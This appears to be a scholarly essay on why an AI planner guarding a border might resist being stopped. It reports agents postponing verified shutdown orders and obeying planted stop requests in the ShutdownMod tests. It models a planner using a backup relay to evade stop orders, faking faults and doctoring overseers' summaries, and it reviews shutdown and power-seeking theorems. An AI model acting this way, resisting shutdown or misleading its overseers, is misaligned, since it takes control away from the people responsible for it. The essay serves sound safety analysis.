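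*Disputed command* is a political problem. A signature shows which key signed an order, but not whether the person holding the key still has the right to give it. In August 1945 a group of Japanese officers plotted to prevent the emperor's surrender broadcast, and one of them drafted an instruction telling all troops to keep fighting. If orders had carried signatures then, both sides might have held valid keys. Onoda's case is also awkward, because his immediate superior had died and the major whose word he accepted did not, strictly, hold that position.

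Sweden has settled one version of this question in advance. In 2024 the government sent every household a brochure on war and crisis saying that the country will never surrender if attacked and that "Any suggestion to the contrary is false" (quoted in Monocle's *Sweden's psychological defence strategy readies citizens for the worst*). The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war* lists disinformation among the threats the brochure is meant to counter. An earlier edition went further, according to the news site The Local, because the duty to resist continued even if Sweden's own leaders announced a surrender.

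In the calculation above, this rule sets the harm of ignoring a genuine surrender at zero, so the threshold is also zero and every surrender order counts as a forgery. An invader gains nothing by imitating or capturing the prime minister. The rule is sensible for a population, because people can tell a surrender from a negotiated ceasefire and will notice when the war is over. A launcher that followed this rule would need some other way to determine when to stop.

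### What current models do with a signature check

Even a perfect check of whether a stop order is genuine helps only if the system acts on the result. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven large language models did so when working as agents, carrying out multi-step jobs with software tools. The jobs were all software work and none involved defence, so the results apply to the border system only by analogy.

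The researchers took records of agents working on jobs, cut each record at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop, and had the model reply. They used 50 jobs from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real programs), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and an AI assistant). They planned 63,000 tests, using six kinds of request at ten points in each job for seven models. The requests were a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production failure that needed the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95 percent of its budget.

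Each stop request came with a valid signature and a reminder that the model could check it. The model could stop, postpone, reject the request, or ask for the check and then decide. Postponing, rejecting and issuing further task commands all counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rates were 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. On SWE-chat, four of the seven models had no failures, and Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 6.1 percent.

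In a smaller set of runs, with 300 planned responses per model and benchmark, the same requests arrived as plain text with no signature and no way to check them. The researchers also hid the overseer's emergency halt 32 times per model in files and query results that the agent read. An agent should ignore an instruction planted there, so stopping counted as a failure in these runs.

| Model | SWE-bench, check / no check | Terminal-Bench, check / no check | Planted requests obeyed |
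|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% / 8.7% | 11.7% / 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% / 16.0% | 8.5% / 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% / 11.0% | 3.9% / 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% / 6.7% | 1.1% / 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% / 3.7% | 0.0% / 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

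The percentages are rates of non-compliance with genuine requests. They fall sharply with the check for most models, but the comparison somewhat overstates the check's benefit because the two sets of runs were scored differently. In the runs without a check, a reply that neither stopped nor chose another option counted as non-compliance. In the runs with one, such a reply counted only if it contained task commands. How often each model registered a stop is a fairer measure. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 stopped 93.9 percent of the time with the check and 77.0 percent without it, and Qwen stopped 73.9 percent of the time with it and 52.5 percent without it, so the check did improve compliance for these two models. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93.3 percent without the check to 71.5 percent with it. The longer list of options may have caused the drop.

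It is also unclear whether the check itself led models to comply. GPT-5.6-Sol used it in only 6.9 percent of its Terminal-Bench responses but stopped in 99.7 percent. It mostly relied on the request's own reassuring line about a signature, which a forger could also write. The experiment did not test that case, because every request in the main runs was genuine and the planted ones appeared only in runs without a check. It therefore measures obedience to genuine orders much better than resistance to forged ones.

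Biyani and colleagues conclude that without a way to check the source, agents trade one failure for the other. Gemini and Qwen fit that description well. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request and obeyed most of the planted ones, while Qwen obeyed none of the planted ones and ignored nearly half of the genuine ones on Terminal-Bench. But all the planted requests used the overseer's wording, and when genuine requests used that wording, Fable 5 failed to comply only 4 percent of the time and DeepSeek always complied. Both also ignored most of the planted copies. The place where a message appeared seems to have given them good evidence of whether to trust it, even without a signature.

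The tests have other weaknesses. Two AI judges could easily recognise the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts as tests, which may have affected how the models behaved. The SWE-chat transcripts looked about as much like tests as real use does. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would get a perfect score, and one that tampered with the off switch might also get one. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) studied such tampering separately in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*.

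The most troubling replies for a defence system are those in which the model confirmed that the order was genuine and still did not stop. They made up 60.8 percent of non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25.1 percent on SWE-bench and 11.4 percent on Terminal-Bench. They were rare as a share of all verified requests, at around 1 percent on SWE-chat, though Qwen reached 5.4 percent there. Some were probably misunderstandings. In 18.5 percent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies that the researchers could classify, the model said it accepted the order and then chose "postpone", apparently to agree.

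A separate AI model sorted the reasons the agents gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6 percent of non-compliant replies). Most of those replies came from Qwen, and in only a few of them did the model use the check that could have settled whether the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task came first (25.8 percent), and on SWE-bench just over half of the replies gave no reason. The reasons a language model gives may not be the real causes of its behavior, and the same applies to Onoda. Still, doubt about the sender is an unlikely explanation for some replies. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and postponed it anyway, giving as its reason that its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". A signature could not have changed that reply, because Kimi had already accepted the order as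 genuine and gave more weight to finishing the job.

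## How a planning system works out that being stopped is a loss

Kimi K3 delayed a shutdown it had verified and gave an unfinished job as its reason, but nobody can be sure that this was the real cause. A conventional planning system is easier to inspect. It lists its available actions, predicts where each one leads, scores the results and takes the action with the highest expected score. If its predictions include the crew switching it off, it scores that outcome like any other and chooses actions that make it more or less likely accordingly.

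### The arithmetic of resisting

Suppose the border system's planner scores the coming day by the expected number of attackers the country's defences will stop. Let *U* be that number if the system keeps running, and *P* the number if the crew stops the system. Let *g* be the chance that the crew stops the system if the planner doesn't resist, *f* the lower chance if it does, and *c* the number of extra attackers who get through because it resists.

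A planner can resist being stopped through an ordinary choice. Suppose it can send launch commands through a backup relay that is slower than the main link and, because of an oversight, often fails to pass on stop orders. The planner scores the relay as it would any other option.

Doing nothing has an expected score of (1 − *g*)*U* + *gP*. Using the relay has an expected score of (1 − *f*)*U* + *fP* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the relay scores higher when

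(*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*) > *c*.

Here *g* − *f* is how much the relay lowers the chance of a stop, and *U* − *P* is the number of attackers a stop would let through.

If *U* = 100, *P* = 0, *g* = 0.3, *f* = 0.05 and *c* = 5, doing nothing yields 0.7 × 100 = 70, and using the relay yields 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90. The planner uses the relay because doing so stops 20 more attackers. This also weakens the crew's control, though no term in the calculation represents survival or disobedience.

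If a second battery would take over after a stop and catch 90 of the 100 attackers, a stop loses only ten. The relay then gains 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is less than the five given up for it. The two are equal at *P* = 80.

| Situation | Doing nothing | Using the relay | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 70 | 90 | Relay |
| Replacement stops 80 | 94 | 94 | Either |
| Replacement stops 90 | 97 | 94.5 | Do nothing |
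| Replacement stops 90, crew has already given the order (*g* = 1) | 90 | 94.5 | Relay |

The last row shows a risk of relying on replacements. When a stop is only possible, the relay lowers the chance of being stopped by 25 percentage points. Once the crew has given the order, the relay lowers that chance by 95 points, assuming it still works as well, and the gain of 9.5 is enough to make the relay worthwhile. A planner that left the crew alone all day could therefore start resisting when the order arrives.

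If the replacement is better than the system itself, *P* exceeds *U* and the planner gains by making a stop more likely. If the replacement would stop 120 attackers, 20 more than the system would, raising the chance of a stop from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.6 × 20 = 12 to the expected number of attackers stopped. The planner might therefore report a fault that doesn't exist so that its operators stop the system.

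All these numbers are the planner's estimates. If it knows of no action that changes the odds of a stop, *f* equals *g* and it has nothing to gain, however large the loss from being stopped.

### Thornley's theorem

The inequality requires numerical scores. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved a related result for agents that have preferences but no such scores. He contrasts these agents with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that can't affect whether people switch it off, so its preferences about that make no difference.

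In Thornley's setup, somebody may be about to press a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. Its choice changes only the probability of a press, so prevention is free. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it predicts will follow.
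- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed. The proof treats the three actions as gambles on the same two outcomes. Since the agent doesn't mind tampering, the actions differ only in their odds, and it chooses the one with the best odds of the outcome it prefers. This matches the inequality with *c* set to zero, where *U* = 100 and *P* = 99.9 would be enough for the agent to resist.

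An agent with no preference about the button would leave it alone, but a second theorem suggests that such neutrality is rare in a useful agent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and always prefers more facts to fewer. It can have a short life or a long one, with zero to five facts in each, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If the agent can compare any two prospects, it can be indifferent in at most six pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that same long life. An air-defence planner that compares short and long watches by the attackers stopped would be in the same position. (Thornley's own design proposal starts by giving up the assumption that the agent can compare everything.)

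A third theorem concerns what an agent will give up to delay being shut down. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it faces shutdown tomorrow, it will give up today's 50 facts to delay the shutdown and find the 101. A more patient agent will give up more. An agent with no patience would be safer in this respect but close to useless, because it could never accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

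Indifference to tampering looks like the easiest assumption to break, since engineers could train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that the training had worked. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn only not to block it, and still build a decoy button, mislead the crew or get another machine to interfere.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that nobody in Thornley's setup has asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, which lowers *U*. It also means that an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to tampering.

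Whether a stop order lowers *U* depends on what the planner scores. If the crew orders a halt because the "attackers" are probably airliners, a planner that counts dead passengers as a loss has strong reason to stop. But if the government has decided for diplomatic reasons to let unarmed drones pass, the order contains no new information about how many drones would get through, so *U* does not change. Thorstad's second route would still work if the planner gives weight to the crew's wishes as such. He considers it a long way from "not always obedient" to causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and Thornley's theorem does not show that the first leads to the second. But a planner would need to be far less disobedient to ignore an order about unarmed drones.

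### What "most reward functions" means

Thornley starts from an agent with given preferences. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked which choices would be best across many possible goals. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves step by step between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if it collects as much reward as possible.

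There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count how many shuffles favour each choice. They say that most reward functions favour a choice if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffles favour that choice as favour the alternative.

Suppose the border system can settle permanently into one of four conditions: off, watching the north, watching the south, or watching both. Each condition has a different reward, 0, 1, 2 or 3, and only the long-run average reward counts. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the three running conditions gets it in the other 18, so staying on is optimal in three-quarters of the assignments. Staying on is optimal more often because it keeps three possible final conditions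 open, while off is a single state that the system cannot leave.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for agents that maximise long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, such an agent would avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though few of those functions resemble the game's usual score. It would do so because dying leads only to the final screen, while staying alive lets it reach thousands of other lasting situations.

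The paper also defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state. Optimal agents don't always seek power in this sense. In one small example, a move leads to more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but has only a one-in-three probability of being optimal, because it is a detour for most goals.

The theorem is of little use for predicting how trained systems behave. It concerns optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The theorem also gives equal weight to every permutation of a reward function, whereas designers try to choose a good reward function. Turner and colleagues reply that a good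 one may be hard to specify.

A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that decisions be optimal. It extends the tendency to many decision rules that are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their settings can direct them to different outcomes. The result covers more systems, but a tendency across possible settings does not predict how a system will behave under the settings engineers choose.

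*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a more damaging objection to the counting. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the border example, engineers could give the system 100 distinguishable standby modes instead of one. The top reward would then fall on a standby mode in 100 of every 103 shuffles, so nearly all of them would favour standing down. Shutdown would be an easy problem if this worked. If it fails because any sensible agent would treat the 100 modes as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

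He adds that an agent maximises its own rewards, not rearranged versions of them. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we rearranged the values that person puts on the four outcomes, most of the arrangements would favour one of the crimes, but we would learn almost nothing about how close the person is to committing any of them.

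Thorstad makes a similar complaint in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* about a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which does deal with training. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, so an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would still have an even chance of stealing an albino one. Thorstad points out that modern systems apply what they learn to similar cases much better than this. He is right about the assumption, but he accepts that systems don't do this perfectly, and orders to stop while under fire may be rare in training.

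The counts over random goals matter less for the border system, because people choose its goal on purpose. We can apply the inequality directly to that goal. If a planner gets points when attackers are stopped, its *U* is well above its *P* unless something else can take the planner's place, whatever most shuffles of its score would favour.

### The convergence argument, step by step

The full argument from instrumental convergence needs five claims:

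1. The system chooses its actions to achieve goals.
2. Staying in operation helps to achieve most goals.
3. The system will therefore act to stay in operation.
4. It will also act to keep its goals from changing.
5. It will do these things to a degree that could end in catastrophe.

Critics dispute all five, and the evidence for them gets weaker towards the end of the list.

### Does the system pursue goals at all?

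Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a clever machine should need desires. Plenty of technology already performs tasks for people, and we can say it wants things only in a loose metaphorical sense. Tarsney is sympathetic to the convergence argument but has doubts here too. His proofs assume that an agent maximises expected utility, the average score of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, but he calls this assumption substantive. He is sceptical of one common defence of it, which is that agents who don't maximise can be led into sure losses, so training would weed them out.

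He answers the broader doubt by arguing that people will build goal-directed systems because they are useful. Developers already connect language models to software that takes a user's objective, has the model draw up a plan, carries it out and revises it. Thornley's theorem also avoids some of the difficulty, because it requires only that an agent behave as if it had certain preferences.

The doubt is weak for a weapon-assignment planner, because engineers wrote the score and the search for its maximum into the software. It is stronger for a language model advising the same crew, because the model's behaviour may not fit any stable score and one cannot simply read off its *U* and *P*.

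### Does staying in operation help?

The best general argument comes from Tarsney. A destroyed agent can have no further effect on events. A surviving agent can usually bring about the future that would have followed its destruction by doing nothing, and it can bring about others by acting. An agent with random goals will therefore choose survival more often than not. Tarsney also shows that a big enough gain in options is worth some risk or sacrifice to any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

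He admits that this is somewhat idealised. In air defence, for example, a battery that is switched on but idle isn't equivalent to one that is off, because an enemy may see the idle battery as a threat and attack it. In a ceasefire, a system whose goal is to keep the peace might do better by being off.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by the philosopher Nate Sharadin, raises a more basic difficulty. The claim that survival promotes a goal requires an account of promotion, which might mean making success more probable or fitting the goal in some other way. Sharadin argues that neither kind of account supports the dangerous version of the thesis. This matters less for a planner with an explicit score, because its designers have already decided what counts as doing better.

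### Will the system act on it?

Gallow thinks the usual argument goes wrong here, because survival can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because he doesn't think the money is worth the effort. In the border example, the replacement battery meant that resistance wasn't worthwhile, even though continuing to run would still have stopped ten more attackers.

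He then tests the thesis by giving an imaginary superintelligence random desires about whole possible worlds. In a single choice between two actions with no later decisions, the agent is equally likely to choose either, even if one of them keeps it alive. With three or more options, some biases appear, but they can be slight. In one of his illustrations, the agent picks its three options with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent.

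Gallow finds biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. He shows that the last of these can favour risking death, so it is not the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to five rounds. It can take the safe option in any one of the five rounds or play all five, which makes six complete plans. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger, so if every plan is equally likely, the agent plays at least once with a probability of five in six. An agent that played all five rounds would have only a 40 percent chance of living.

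This undercuts the claim that rationality alone leads a system to seek survival. It doesn't affect the inequality, since Gallow accepts that particular goals can favour staying on. His results assume that desires are drawn at random, which he grants for the sake of argument but doesn't find obvious. He suggests that training a system for a task makes it more likely to desire that task than any of the countless alternatives. If he is right, a system trained to defend a border is more likely to want to stay on than his theorems imply.

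The clearest results in Tarsney's partial defence apply when one option offers everything another does and more. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and his theorems often don't rank such options.

Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would serve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The inequality can accommodate this. If the planner gives obedience a weight *w*, it resists only when

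(*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*) > *c* + *w*.

With the original numbers, the left side is 25 and the cost is five, so any *w* above 20 keeps the planner from using the relay. But a fixed weight may be too small on an exceptional day. In a raid ten times as large, *U* is 1,000 and the left side rises to 250, so *w* must exceed 245. Thornley similarly warns that a trained aversion that was strong enough in every test may give way when the agent finds an unprecedented opportunity. Thorstad's objection shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but how reassuring that is depends on knowing the size of *w*, which nobody can yet measure reliably in trained systems.

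### Will it guard its goals?

Gallow partly agrees with Bostrom on this point. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between A and B, or accept new desires that will certainly make it choose A. Two of the three possible futures require it to keep its present desires. If it is equally likely to rank any of the three highest, the probability that it keeps its desires is two in three.

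The border planner has a similar reason to prevent changes to its settings. Suppose the crew wants to shrink the protected area from two provinces to one. By its present score, the planner would stop only 50 attackers after the change, so *P* is 50. With the other numbers as before, preventing the change gains 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 and loses five.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards. They may well be right about rationality, but what a planner does depends on how its software scores the future. If the software scores the future after a change by the old settings, the planner will protect those settings. If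 it scores each period by the settings in force at the time, the planner may not protect them, and may even choose a change that makes a high score easier to reach.

### Does it end in catastrophe?

The best-known worry about power-seeking AI concerns all of humanity. Thorstad examines Joe Carlsmith's version of it. Carlsmith predicts that it will become possible and attractive to build powerful agents, but that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying. He predicts that some of the unsafe agents will seek power over people, and that their power-seeking would grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, which he counts as an existential catastrophe.

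According to Thorstad, defenders of the argument fail to distinguish three claims. The first, that power would help with many goals, is fairly easy to show. The second, that many agents will pursue power, is harder to show. The third and strongest, which the argument needs, is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people seek money in some form, for example, but hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad argues that neither informal arguments nor theorems like that of Turner and colleagues establish the third claim.

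The usual argument for it is that training can instil badly wrong goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines people telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older language model, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. He takes such answers as a sign that modern systems don't interpret instructions so crudely. That is some evidence, but a model's answer to an ethical question is a weak guide to what it does during a task. In the ShutdownMod tests, some models confirmed that a stop order was genuine and carried on anyway.

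Other philosophers still defend the wider argument. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count instrumental convergence among the reasons to expect AI systems to seek power and self-preservation. Tarsney defends only part of this argument. He thinks convergence best predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because such power serves almost any goal better than the alternatives do.

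A border air-defence system has no such chance. It cannot build missiles, recruit allies or leave its launchers, so Thorstad's objection to the final step largely holds for it. But the harm here is much smaller. The planner that chose the slow relay never sought power over anyone, yet it could still keep its launchers armed for hours after the crew ordered it to stand down.

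## What is particular about the goal of protecting borders and people

The inequality that led the planner to its slow relay would apply equally to software running a bakery or a delivery fleet, but a defence mandate changes the size of the terms. Most features of the mandate increase the loss the system expects from being stopped, though a few can reduce it.

### A task that never ends

The goal of protecting a border is never finished, because the system must keep preventing attacks. A delivery robot can be switched off after it leaves the parcel on the doorstep without affecting its goal, but switching off a border system at any point could interfere with its goal. Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* applies the argument for self-preservation to almost any long-term goal, including one that operators set, and a protective mandate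 with no end date is a clear case.

Years without an attack don't show that it is safe to turn the system off. If the true risk of attack were 20 percent a year, ten years without an attack would still happen about one time in nine. The system was also running during those years, so they provide very little evidence about the risk with it off. A planner that has never been stopped has to guess that risk.

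Extra safety never becomes worthless. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, cutting the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent saves ten expected lives a year. Halving it again saves five, and after ten halvings the next one still saves about a hundredth of a life. A commander would have stopped long before then, because other units need the money and the interceptors. A planner scored only on attacks will accept any measure that doesn't worsen its score, including one that makes the system slightly harder to switch off. The fault is in a score that omits the drawbacks of added protection, which is an easy omission to make in defence because few officials want to write down how many deaths are acceptable.

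### Gaps that nobody can make up later

An air-defence system that is off during the hour when missiles arrive can't make up for it afterwards, whereas a factory that loses an hour can run overtime. An AI planner with a protective goal therefore always has a reason to postpone a stop order, because the crew can still stop the system later but nobody can undo an attack.

The system's incentive to resist being switched off depends partly on how long a restart takes. If a missile reaches the town in eight minutes and the launchers need 20 minutes to start, the town has no defence while they are off. If they need two minutes and another radar can give the warning, switching them off adds very little risk. An order to hold fire is less risky than switching off, because tracking continues. Engineers can therefore weaken the incentive to resist by shortening the restart.

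Launching is also irreversible, since an airliner that has been shot down can't be recovered. A score that counts both kinds of loss would often favour keeping the radars on and holding fire when in doubt, which is usually what the crew would want too.

### An opponent who wants the system off

Unlike most delivery robots, a border defense system has an enemy who gains from any gap in cover and can wait for one. A 2 percent yearly risk of attack averages about 0.0055 percent a day. But if the enemy watches the radars and has a 1 percent chance of attacking on any day they are off, a day off is about 180 times as dangerous as an average day, even if the order to switch off was genuine and the crew had a good reason for it. If the enemy can't tell that the system is off, much of this extra danger disappears, so hiding a shutdown makes it safer for the system to obey the order.

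Bengio warns that the pressure of a military arms race can also make developers careless. They could easily neglect to test whether a stop function works under jamming.

### How far "threat" can stretch

Suppose 10,000 objects approach the border in a year and five of them are hostile. Narrow criteria flag five objects, of which four are hostile. Wider criteria flag 105, including all five hostile ones. A score that counts only missed hostile objects favours the wider criteria, although they put 100 harmless aircraft at risk. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was using very broad criteria of this kind.

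What counts as a threat can also extend back from a missile in flight to the launcher that might fire it, and then to the factory that builds launchers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most tasks, that is responsible for cyber defence. It interprets its mandate broadly and launches pre-emptive attacks on any system it considers potentially hostile.

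In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and one model would strike first when it assessed itself as vulnerable. These models have since been superseded, and they played national leaders who were free to choose their actions, unlike an air-defence planner whose criteria only the crew can change. The danger is greater when software learns its own criteria or a language model advises on them.

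On the widest reading, a threat is anything that makes an attack more likely. An order to stand down can then count as one.

### A ceasefire that looks like a loss

Suppose the country is fighting a neighbour over an offshore island, and about 100 soldiers die there each month. The neighbour offers a ceasefire if the air defences along the border stand down for a year. The border system estimates that standing down would raise the yearly risk of a large raid from 2 percent to 6 percent. The government's analysts accept both figures, and the government orders the stand-down anyway.

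If a raid would kill 1,000 people, expected deaths at the border rise from 20 to 60. A planner that counts only those deaths will treat the order as a loss of 40 lives. The government also counts the 1,200 soldiers who would die in another year of fighting, and it may look further ahead. Suppose a treaty follows the ceasefire and cuts the risk of a raid to 0.5 percent a year for the next ten years, while without a ceasefire the risk stays at 2 percent.

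| What counts | Expected deaths if the system stays armed | Expected deaths if it stands down |
|---|---|---|
| Raids on the border, this year | 20 | 60 |
| Raids on the border, eleven years, treaty follows | 220 | 110 |
| Raids and the island fighting, this year | 1,220 | 60 |

If the risk returns to 2 percent whenever the talks fail, standing down saves lives at the border over the eleven years as long as the chance of a treaty is above about 27 percent. A longer horizon favours obeying in this case, though it usually gives a system more reason to stay on.

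Better forecasting would not settle the conflict, because nobody disputes the forecast. The government may also care about prisoners coming home, deaths in the neighbouring country, or a promise to an ally. Engineers could in principle add all of these to the planner's score, but the score would still leave out the government's view that the decision belongs to it, even if it decides wrongly. No estimate of deaths accounts for that view, so the planner would have to give weight to the order itself.

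*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists several reasons why an AI system might not carry out a control action. The system may judge that complying would be hazardous, optimise only some of the intended goals, or rank the goals differently than people intended. Launchers that stay armed through the ceasefire fit all three. For the first reason, the paper supposes that the AI understands the system's objectives better than its controller does. That could happen, but a planner scored on too narrow a measure would give the same explanation for disobeying.

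In Payne's games, no language model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, though a language model might seem more likely than a raid-counting planner to see the case for a concession. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Every game ended with a winner and nobody had the authority to order the models to cease fire, so the result is evidence about their readiness to make concessions, and we can infer little from it about obedience.

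### Hamilton's drone and the next loophole

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a hypothetical drone that killed its own operator. He first presented it as a simulation, but later said he "mis-spoke" and that it was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). The Air Force said it had never tested an armed AI in this way, even in simulation, but Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible.

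DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* quotes the story of a drone that earns points by destroying surface-to-air missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbids a strike, so the drone kills the operator. When the trainers teach it that killing the operator loses points, it instead destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders.

The first penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that each site is worth ten points and the operator forbids 30 of every 100 strikes. Silencing the operator is then worth 300 points. A penalty of 1,000 points makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone can still gain the 300 points in other ways. After the trainers penalise attacks on the tower, the drone might fly behind a hill where the radio doesn't reach, or strike before asking. Each new penalty blocks one method without reducing the reward for finding another.

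Changing what earns points would help. If the drone scored only for sites that the operator had explicitly approved, it would earn no points by killing the operator. However, it would have an incentive to mislead the operator to win approval.

Experts doubted the story from the start. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that it could not have happened as described and that the Pentagon's review process would have caught such a fault. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, said that when trained agents do surprising things, they have usually taken directions literally or found a loophole in the reward, and have rarely developed some higher understanding and turned on their controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris before the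 last brick fell so that it would never lose.

This is a good reason to doubt the plot. A drone learning by trial and error would learn to attack the tower only if the simulation let it hit the tower and then stopped delivering the operator's orders. But the Tetris program supports Hamilton's broader point, since its designers presumably never thought to forbid pausing.

### A goal of protecting everyone

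Hamilton's drone earned points for destroying missile sites and, until the trainers added a penalty, lost none if its operator died. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a goal of protecting people is safer in that it rules out destroying the population, but that it offers little protection to the few people who hold the override.

The first half of the argument is simple. A system that values the welfare of a population would defeat its own purpose by destroying it. (The exact wording matters, because an empty country suffers no attacks on its people, so a goal of preventing such attacks doesn't require anyone to be alive.)

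The second half concerns what Clark calls capture, in which a system degrades its overseers' information, options or coordination so that they no longer use the override effectively. The border system could do this by leaving out of its daily summary whatever might lead the commander to order a stop. Capture differs from earned trust, where the overseers keep their full power to intervene, see accurately what the system is doing, and decide to leave it alone.

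Capture harms the overseers, and a goal that includes their welfare counts that harm. The question is how much it counts. Let *ρ* be the overseers' share of the protected population, and let *μ* be the share of an overseer's own welfare that capture destroys, which is at most 1. Let *N* be what the system gains from capture, after subtracting its costs and the risk of discovery, as a fraction of the most the goal could achieve. The goal itself deters capture only if

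*N* ≤ *μρ*.

Since *μ* can't exceed 1, this requires *ρ* to be at least as large as *N*. With 200 overseers among 10 million protected people, *ρ* is 0.002 percent. If capture gains 1 percent of the goal, the gain is 500 times the largest possible penalty. At least 100,000 people would have to share the override before the penalty could match that gain. Clark's figures range from about 20,000 overseers for all of humanity, or 0.00025 percent, to 200 overseers in a community of 10,000, or 2 percent.

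In the ceasefire example, the system estimates that staying armed saves 40 expected lives this year. Killing all 200 overseers to stay armed would take more lives than it saved, so a goal that counts every life would rule it out. Doctoring their summaries would do much less harm. If it reduced each overseer's welfare by 1 percent, the total loss would be equivalent to two lives. But if a raid would kill 100,000 people instead of 1,000, staying armed saves 4,000 expected lives, and the goal no longer rules out even the killings. The deterrent against open violence would then have to come from elsewhere, mainly from the chance of detection and a severe response.

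The argument depends on several conditions:

- The goal adds up welfare person by person, with everyone counting equally.
- The harm from capture falls only on the captured overseers.
- The system treats its goal and its own competence as settled, so it sees no value in being corrected.
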